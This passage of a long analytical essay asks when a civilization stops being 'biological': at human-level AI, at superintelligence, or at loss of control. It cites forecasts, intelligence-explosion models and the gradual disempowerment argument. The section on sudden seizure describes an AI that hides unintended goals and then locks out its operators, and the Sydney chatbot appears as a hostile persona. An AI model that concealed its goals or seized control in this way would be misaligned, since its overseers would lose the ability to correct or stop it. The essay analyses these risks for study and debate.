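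The survey is still good evidence of how much the wording matters, but its dates of 2047 and 2116 are too old to use as current estimates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations 48 years earlier. In 2023 the respondents also expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, less than three years later, OpenAI disclosed a proof for one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the company said that an internal model had generated the proof, and it used another of its models to formalize and verify the result.

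### A forecast with a condition attached

A more recent forecast, from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), uses an economic definition. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. Its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system can cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The system is compared with how well people did these jobs in 2025, so the standard does not rise if professionals improve by using AI.

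Experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median among "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of prediction, was 2047.

All these dates assume that, at some time before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065 and moves the date to the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because it combines medians that may belong to different people, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the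 experts sound more confident than they were.

The forecast is also for the date when a panel agrees that a system meets the definition. The panel could take years to recognize such a system, or could disagree about it indefinitely. The institute's report is inconsistent about the definition, since a footnote describes AGI as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, without mentioning the 90th percentile.

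The panel may have been too cautious, since AI had nearly reached one of its forecasts for the end of 2026 by early May. The experts' median forecast was that AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organization METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

### Whether it has already happened

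In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI is already here. As Johnson reported for the University of California, they think critics demand more of machines than of people. No human knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so they think an AGI shouldn't have to either.

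They proposed three tiers of evidence. The lowest is the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that anyone who says individual humans have general intelligence should say the same of these models.

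Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date earlier still. In a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, he argued that the language models of the time were already AGIs because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he separates generality from skill. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues had replied to this argument that a system which can attempt any task but often gets it wrong isn't good enough.

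Company executives have also said that AGI has arrived, but less precisely. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang then declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, observed that neither man had named a definition or a test.

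The psychologist Gary Marcus, with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, replied to Chen's group in *Nature* and at greater length elsewhere. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the three argued that good results on known tests are poor evidence of the ability to cope with new situations, which is what AGI originally meant. They wrote that language models have no persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and correct their work. They dismissed the mathematical results of the time as searches through existing techniques, applied to isolated and sometimes merely obscure problems.

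Part of this case is less convincing now. The Navier–Stokes problem is not obscure, and Astra has also done well on ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But the organization behind the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI, and the complaint about goals and supervision doesn't depend on test scores.

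Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, which also raises the question of what the test measures. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

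Some philosophers object to judging intelligence by performance at all. In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough table of stored answers could pass any test taken by keyboard, and that nobody would call the table intelligent. He thinks we are right to infer intelligence from other people's behavior because we know they produce that behavior much as we do. Chen's group would reply that we credit other people with understanding without ever looking inside their heads.

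Maudlin's objection matters more to the postbiological hypothesis than to most debates about AI. A machine that behaves intelligently can take jobs or win wars, whatever goes on inside it. But Dick claims that most *intelligence* in the universe is artificial, and look-up tables would not make that true, however many there were. He assumed that machines can be functionally equivalent to minds, so anyone who agrees with Maudlin has a reason to reject the hypothesis before considering dates.

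As of December 2026, human-level AI exists under the more lenient definitions but not under the strictest. The best models almost certainly meet the standard of Chen's group. They have probably also reached Competent AGI, which requires only median skill on most cognitive tasks. Nobody can demonstrate this, however, because there are large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, as Burnell and colleagues found.

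To get a full score under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI would need lasting memory as well as every other ability on their list. Astra does not appear to meet the LEAP definition. It scored 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on AutomationBench, although such scores don't translate directly into percentiles of professionals. No machine can do every task better and more cheaply than people, since that would include physical work such as wiring a house.

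| Definition | What AI must do | Date | Years after 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Handle an open-ended range of tasks, even if poorly | 2023 or earlier | 123 or fewer |
| Chen's group | Show the breadth and depth of an individual human | Early 2026 or before | 126 or fewer |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Probably by 2026 | About 126 |
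| Hendrycks and colleagues | Get full marks on ten abilities | None given; 57% in 2025 | Unknown |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Beat workers at every task, more cheaply | 2047, as forecast in 2023 | 147 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if the panel agrees before 2100 | 150 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Beat workers in every occupation, more cheaply | 2116, as forecast in 2023 | 216 |

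### A planet with two kinds of peer

Suppose the civilization in the earlier example, which builds human-level AI 150 years after its first radio, has eight billion people and soon a million such machines, each as able as a capable person. The people own the machines and the power stations, elect the governments, command the armies, and can switch off any machine. Is this still a biological civilization?

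By most ordinary standards, this civilization is still biological. Machines make up about one in 8,000 of its able minds, far short of the majority that Dick's definition of a postbiological civilization requires. Astronomers who pointed a radio telescope at the planet would be listening to biological beings. If the machines became better and cheaper than people at every job, many people would lose their jobs, but they could still vote and own property.

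The definitions allow for such a planet. Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A machine could therefore qualify in a laboratory one day, and the government could ban it the next. If human-level AI is the end point, the biological phase of that civilization ended when the machine qualified, despite the ban.

The best argument for this end point is that it leads to the others. Because software is easy to copy, once a machine can do the work of an AI researcher, its owners can run thousands of copies to help design better machines, which in turn speed up the research. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median estimate of a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If machines take control and then outnumber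 people soon afterward, dating the end of the biological phase to human-level AI misplaces it by only a few decades. The error would be far larger if people kept control for thousands of years.

Human-level AI does end something, because once it arrives humans are, in the words of Chen's group, "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". It is also easier to date than the other end points. Engineers can test a machine and record the day it passes, whereas a society might lose control of its machines without anyone noticing when it happened. But this works only once everyone has agreed on the test, and AI researchers can't agree on whether human-level AI has already arrived.

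The argument that human-level AI begins the later changes is also weaker than it looks, because a civilization could lose control, or die, before it built a machine that matches people across the full range of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could do all AI research without human input, and others could engineer a pandemic or attack a country's power grid. A machine might do any of these things and still fail a test of hearing or long-term memory. Garrett's scenario, in which rival groups fight a war with automated weapons, doesn't require AGI either.

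Human-level AI isn't enough to end a biological civilization. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality alone does not bring about general social change. A technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to further inventions. Most of the definitions also leave out physical work. An AGI that can't mine metals, build chips or repair a power line depends on people to keep it running and would stop soon after they did. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "self-sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. Such a system is much closer to what Shostak meant by a successor.

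Chen's group doesn't require an AGI to act on its own. They compare today's models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. So the definition that AI most clearly satisfies allows a completely passive machine. If the group is right, Earth has had machines with general intelligence since early 2026 at the latest, and people still own, govern and outnumber them. Anyone who accepts that claim and treats human-level AI as the end point has to say that Earth's biological phase is over, which is hard to reconcile with what astronomers mean when they tell each other to stop looking for biological beings.

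A stricter definition, which requires a machine to match people at every ability, avoids this result, but the first machine to meet it may already be superhuman at most of them. Machine abilities are very uneven, and some passed the human level long ago. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. By the time a machine's memory or its grasp of social situations has caught up with ours, its mathematics may be far beyond anything a human can follow. Machines may never stop at the human level, which Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, described to Musser as "an arbitrary point".

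## Superintelligence as the end point

The biological phase could instead end when machines far surpass human intelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't depend on substrate, so Schneider's people with improved neurons would qualify if they were intelligent enough. It doesn't specify how large the margin must be, or whether a superintelligence must outperform individuals or people working together.

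### Better than whom?

The lowest reasonable bar for superintelligence is to outperform the best human in every field, from mathematics to law. No person has come close to this, but people do much of their hardest work in organizations. No engineer could design a modern airliner alone, so a machine might be better than each engineer at Boeing and still be unable to do what Boeing does. A higher bar is therefore to outperform the best companies, laboratories and governments, and the highest is to outperform all of humanity together.

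Copying makes it easier to go from AI that beats an expert to AI that beats an organization. A company with one AI as good as its best engineer can run thousands of copies as a department, if it has enough computers. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a milestone that shows how much computers could matter. AI reaches it when it can do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States as well as top experts, but it has to be able to do only a tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. An AI that barely qualified could use all of the country's AI computing power and still fill only about a fifth of the jobs.

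In Space.com's *Looking for E.T.?*, Shostak set the highest threshold, predicting that once a machine matches one human, "within five years, its successor is more intelligent than all humanity combined". He cited Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power, but that growth alone is far too slow. If intelligence added up like processing power, going from one person to eight billion would take 33 doublings, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. At the traditional pace of one doubling every two years, that would take 66 years. Doing it in five would require a doubling about every eight weeks.

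Intelligence probably can't be summed so simply, and people could build more machines instead of waiting for faster ones. Still, Shostak's figure makes sense only if something speeds up the improvement enormously. He expected AI to direct its own evolution, which is the usual reason for thinking the step could be short.

### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good set out this reasoning in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a still better one. Good called this repeated improvement an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough" to tell people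 how to keep it under control.

Good's machine is better than everyone at everything from the start, but the loop can begin with AI that merely helps with AI research. A researcher thinks of a way to get better results from the same computing power, writes the code, runs an experiment and works out what the result means. The ideas that succeed go into the next model. If that model is better at any of these jobs, the next round of research goes faster, and a still better model arrives sooner.

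AI development can continue without people once AI can do every job involved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. The company wrote that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

Even a closed loop might not explode. Suppose that AI speeds up AI research by some factor, that the factor takes a year to double for the first time, and that each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. The time for ten doublings, in years, is:

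1 + b + b² + … + b⁹ = (1 − b¹⁰)/(1 − b)

| b | What happens to each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Takes 30% less time than the last | 3.2 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time (the sum is simply ten) | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 20% more time than the last | 26 years |

If b is 0.7, infinitely many doublings would take only 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3 years, so growth would continue until it hit a physical limit. The AI Futures Project used a value of about 0.7 in its original model for *AI 2027*. When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, counting only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, the median value was 1.2, and 38% of the simulations had a value below 1. The group's central case therefore changed from growth that speeds up by itself to growth that gradually slows down unless more computing power keeps it going.

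### What could slow the loop

Ideas need testing, and tests use computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple formula in which labor and computing power for experiments are equally important:

rate of discovery = √(labor × computing power)

Researchers who work nine times as fast with the same computers make discoveries only three times as fast. Thomas Kwa considered a harsher case, where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing speeds up the other half, even instantaneous coding only doubles output. That is one reason to be careful with Anthropic's statistic that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

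Discoveries also get harder, because researchers find the easiest ones first. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

Some research steps take time however capable the researcher is. A new AI method, for example, is no use until someone has trained a model with it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this delay to the AI Futures Project's model, which made very fast intelligence explosions less likely. Experiments in other fields can be much slower. A machine might design a drug in an afternoon, but unless it could predict the result, it would need ten years to learn whether the drug prevents heart attacks over ten years. These other fields matter because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires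 superiority in virtually every field, and an explosion in AI research produces that only if the skill carries over to them.

Physical production is slow too, since more computing power requires chip factories, power stations, and people or robots to build them. But automating production could eventually speed up AI progress. The AI Futures Project leaves automated chip design and manufacturing out of its model and expects them to have longer lead times than software. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, thought the model's explosions were too slow, partly because this automation could still make a difference within a few years.

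### The milestones and their dates

The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term AGI and forecasts more precise milestones instead.

| Milestone | Work it covers | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Coding at an AI company | Can replace the entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI software research | Makes every human researcher obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | All AI software research | Beats the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
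| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as good as the top human experts |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Beats the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional |

The project measures the gap for AI researchers in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 740, a Superintelligent AI Researcher would have to be nine above the median. In a normal distribution, that is about one person in nine quintillion (9 × 10¹⁸), so no company will ever have a human researcher at that level.

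Top-Expert-Dominating AI meets the lowest bar for superintelligence only if matching the best humans is enough. It could equally count as a strict form of human-level AI, and the group has labeled it "AGI" in charts of its past forecasts. The Superhuman AI Researcher is better than a whole organization, but only in one field. A company that had it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human researchers in the world. None of the milestones compares AI with humanity as a whole.

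In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Most of their methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, extending AI's share of the research tasks at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from the same company.

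The time from there to superintelligence is harder to forecast. In a simple model by Tom Davidson, superintelligence arrives around November 2027 if better software is enough to sustain an explosion. The Superhuman AI Researcher would then have to arrive earlier that year. In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to Artificial Superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in under three years.

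All the November forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments do slow it, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The assumption seriously limits how well the forecasts apply to other civilizations, since there is no reason to think every species would build superintelligence as fast as it could.

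### The evidence from METR

The biggest reason for the new forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

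Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, explained that doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Part of the progress comes from adding computing power, so discoveries must come roughly two to three times as fast to double the total. In her formula, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' speed, so they must work about four to nine times as fast. Because discoveries keep getting harder, she guessed that the speedup must now be around tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a twelvefold speedup.

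Lifland and colleagues took METR's result to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They concluded that their model had been too slow. That is reasonable, but such a surprising measurement could also be too high.

METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when that analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how the team separated AI's contribution from other causes. The assessment is good evidence that the loop has started, but much weaker evidence about how long it will keep accelerating.

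### The case for a slower step

Some forecasters expected a longer wait. FutureSearch (2025), which had worked on the forecasts for *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the project's other forecasters thought. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) put the near-complete automation of AI research about five years later than the AI Futures Project now does. It also criticized the group's model for depending too much on whether the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing that assumption could move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

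In August 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project still allowed for a long wait. Brendan Halstead gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2050, and Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubted that AI could far outperform people at most real-world tasks. They predicted, for instance, that it would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. Such a limit is plausible for elections, which depend on so much that nobody can know in advance, but less so for mathematics, where AI has solved problems that nobody had been able to solve. A machine could therefore be far ahead of people in some fields and only slightly ahead in others. Whether it counted as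 a superintelligence would then depend on how many exceptions "virtually all" in the definition allows.

METR's assessment makes the slower forecasts for automating AI research look less likely than they did in early 2026. But even some people who expect rapid progress think the latest forecasts are too fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, if nobody slows down.

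### A gap of 1, 10 or 50 years

The step from human-level AI to superintelligence could therefore take less than a year or several decades. If human-level AI arrived in 2026, as it did under the more lenient definitions, that was 126 years after the starting point of 1900.

| Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Year of superintelligence | Length of the biological phase | Increase over 126 years |
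|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2027 | 127 years | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 2036 | 136 years | 8% |
| 50 years | 2076 | 176 years | 40% |

An astronomer who says the biological phase lasts "a few hundred years" can ignore all three gaps. Even a 50-year gap is shorter than the 93 years between the earliest and latest dates for human-level AI.

The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence matters more if it can be much longer than 50 years. In the earlier example, a civilization forbids anything stronger than human-level AI for ten thousand years. Its biological phase lasts 150 years if human-level AI ends it and at least 10,150 years if superintelligence does. The choice of end point therefore matters greatly if a civilization can prevent an intelligence explosion, but makes almost no difference if one quickly follows human-level AI.

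### An obedient superintelligence

Suppose another civilization builds a superintelligence 130 years after its first radio, and the machine is more intelligent than all its makers combined. It does what the elected government asks, including designing vaccines, drafting treaties and watching for asteroids. People usually take its advice, but they have kept a slow and expensive railway because they like it, and they once switched the machine off for ten years to see how they would manage without it. Ten thousand years later, the civilization still has eight billion biological people, and they still decide what happens.

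If superintelligence is the end point, this civilization's biological phase lasted 130 years. If the end point is either of the other two remaining candidates, loss of control or replacement, the phase has lasted 10,130 years and continues. The longer figure fits the astronomers' question much better, because a message from this planet would come from biological beings who had decided to send it, even if the machine had designed the transmitter.

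Greater ability does not by itself give a machine power. Chess programs have been better than every human player for many years without gaining any control over how the game is run. Bostrom distinguished between an oracle, which answers questions, a genie, which carries out commands, and a sovereign, which pursues broad goals in the world. Any of them could be superintelligent, but only a sovereign has a mandate to act without orders. Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to help people control it would have been pointless if superior intelligence always ended human control.

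This civilization could reasonably be called postbiological anyway. Dick's hypothesis is about where most intelligence is, and if one machine is more intelligent than eight billion people combined, most of the planet's intelligence is arguably in the machine. This argument requires the strictest threshold for superintelligence, since a machine that only beats each expert might contribute a small part of the total. It also depends on intelligence adding up across minds, so that one very large mind can outweigh billions of small ones. However, Dick's definition refers to most intelligent *life*, which suggests counting minds instead, and by that count people outnumber the machine eight billion to one.

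A more practical objection is that nobody could keep such a machine obedient for 10,000 years. If the chance of losing control were 1% per century, the chance of keeping it for 100 centuries would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 10% per century, it would be about one in 38,000. The objection may well be right, but the loss of control might come centuries after the machine became superintelligent. Mowshowitz, who fears that outcome, distinguishes the date when AI gains a capability from the date when human decisions can no longer change the course of events. He saw a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, but thought humanity was unlikely to pass the point of no return that year.

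## Loss of biological control as the end point

People worried about machines taking control long before computers existed. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned that "day by day we are becoming more subservient" to machines, in a passage that Dick quotes. Butler pointed to the growing number of people who spent their lives tending and improving machinery. No machine of the time could make a plan, so Butler was describing dependence rather than conquest. A mill worker, for example, had to keep pace with the loom.

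A century later, MacGowan and Ordway blamed machine intelligence instead. They were sure that machines could be intelligent, and *The Mind of the Machine* quotes their claim that a general-purpose digital computer can think "in every sense of the word". In their view, a biological society that develops highly intelligent automata "must resign itself to being completely dominated and controlled" by them. The only way they saw to prevent this was to keep the automata far less intelligent than their makers, and to destroy the automata or wipe their memories at regular intervals.

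If a civilization loses control at about the time it builds human-level AI, those two end points nearly coincide. But to take over, an intelligent machine also needs a reason and some means, such as weapons, money or people who follow its suggestions.

### What it means to be in control

Whether biological beings control their civilization depends on who sets its main course, who could change that course, and who could take the power back from whoever holds it now. The main course includes decisions about whether to go to war, how to use most of the planet's energy, and whether to build more capable machines.

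A constitution can be a misleading guide to who holds power. The British monarch may refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. A whole population could likewise keep formal authority but lose real influence. Its elected government might sign every law while machines drafted the laws, predicted their effects and explained them to politicians who could not judge any of it for themselves.

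People can let somebody else decide without losing control, however. Many legislatures, for example, let a central bank set interest rates and can end the arrangement by passing another law.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who write at length about losing control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to choose and change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole. Someone can command other things and still lack control, as when a farmer with a great harvest goes hungry because they can't cook.

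Under this definition, people don't need to control every AI to control their future, and they could lose control of it even if no AI gained control. For example, if simple trading programs wrecked the grain market and nobody could repair it, people would have lost control of their food supply even though the programs didn't control it either. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause some loss of control, and that the potential for this has long existed.

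Their definition is useful but much too broad for an end point. They point out that control has levels and is always relative to somebody, so one group can lose it while another keeps it. The biological phase ends only if biological beings as a whole permanently lose control of the main course of events.

Official bodies mostly use "loss of control" in a narrower sense. The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes it as AI systems operating outside human control, according to the summary by Chin and colleagues. More than 100 experts worked on the report, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing the risk of loss of control among its priorities.

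Losing control of AI systems is different from losing control of a civilization, and either can happen without the other. A rogue program running undetected on rented servers would be outside human control, but governments could carry on as before. The population might also gradually lose its say in anything important even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

### Taking the power back

Reversibility is the best test of whether a civilization has passed this end point. Biological beings have lost control if they could not take back the main decisions even if most of them wanted to, seriously tried and were willing to accept any loss they could survive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a similar idea at the top of its severity scale, where corrective measures no longer work.

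| Arrangement | Who formally decides | Who really decides | Can people take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central bank sets interest rates | The legislature | The bank | Yes, by changing the law |
| AI runs the power grid, and engineers still practice running it by hand | The government | The AI | Yes, within days |
| AI runs the grid, and nobody else knows how | The government | The AI | Yes, after years of training |
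| AI commands an automated army and ignores orders | The government | The AI | No, unless people can defeat it |

The third row shows why dependence on AI is not enough for a permanent loss of control. Suppose it takes ten years to train new engineers, and the cities would run out of food ten days after a blackout. The government can't switch the AI off tomorrow, but it can train engineers while the AI keeps the power on, then switch the AI off in ten years. The dependence becomes irreversible only if something prevents the training.

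Under this test, the biological phase continues even if one person commands all the machines and everyone else has lost control, because a biological being still sets the civilization's course. The phase could end when that person dies, if no successor can command the machines.

Whether people could take back control if they wanted to is not a clear test when machines influence what they want. A population that grew up with machine-made advice and entertainment might never want to take anything back. It would be wrong to say that these people were in control merely because they had never tested it. It seems fair to say that they have lost control if the machines would stop such a wish from forming or spreading. But parents, churches and advertisers have always shaped what people want, so there is no sharp line between influence and control.

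Even where the test has a clear answer, the people concerned may not know it. The answer depends on what would happen if they tried, and they can find out for certain only by trying. A month-long drill with the machines switched off would show that people can manage without them for a month, but not that the machines would allow a permanent shutdown. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may lose control in steps too subtle to detect until they have already ceded their authority.

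Astronomers would find it far harder to tell who was in control. A radio telescope can detect a transmission, but it can't show whether the planet's people or its machines would prevail if they disagreed about sending it. Asking wouldn't help much, because an answer from a planet 500 light-years away would arrive 1,000 years after the question, and whoever replied might be mistaken about who was in charge.

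### A sudden seizure

The more familiar way to lose control is for machines to seize it. In the usual scenario, an AI has goals its makers did not intend, hides them until it has an advantage nobody can overcome, and then acts abruptly. An intelligence explosion would make this easier, because people would have little time to notice how capable the AI had become.

An AI that manages a planet's satellites, banks and automated weapons might lock out all its operators one afternoon. Historians could date the takeover to the hour, but by the reversibility test, people would have lost control earlier, when the last independent means of stopping the AI disappeared. That might have been months before, while the AI was still obeying every order. Even in a sudden takeover, then, the exact date marks only when people discovered that they had lost control.

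### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI seizes power or tries to gain it. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) traces the idea to a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, in which humanity goes "out with a whimper" as human reasoning becomes unable to compete.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need human labor and thought to function, and the authors think this need is much of the reason the systems serve people well. Its effect is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

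In the economy, wages connect people's work to what businesses make for them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and payments for labor have stayed near 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, and you have money because somebody wants your work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, businesses stop paying workers for it and have less reason to make what those people need.

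Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI even if their managers dislike it, because a firm that waits for a person to approve each decision loses business to one that doesn't. Expectations add to this pressure. People who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, and the shortage of trained people makes AI more necessary.

The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 90% of all spending and AI systems direct 10%. If the human share grows by 2% a year and the AI share by 10%, after 50 years people will spend 2.7 times as much but direct only 17% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

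Culture has depended on people because ideas and customs needed human minds to survive. A belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm any belief could do. AI can produce and spread ideas with far less help from people, so that limit weakens. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the same character in other companies' models.

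They compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole could flourish in the same way and still have little effect on civilization's direction.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. AI could reduce the need for people in all three roles. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can question an order, but an automated army or civil service might do neither. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

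Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state would only move the problem if it tried to rescue a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, but the state would no longer need their taxes. It would have more power over them and less reason to care what they thought.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz notes that disempowerment is gradual compared with the standard scenarios of a sudden takeover. It need not take centuries, and it could overlap with the arrival of superintelligence.

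### What the critics dispute

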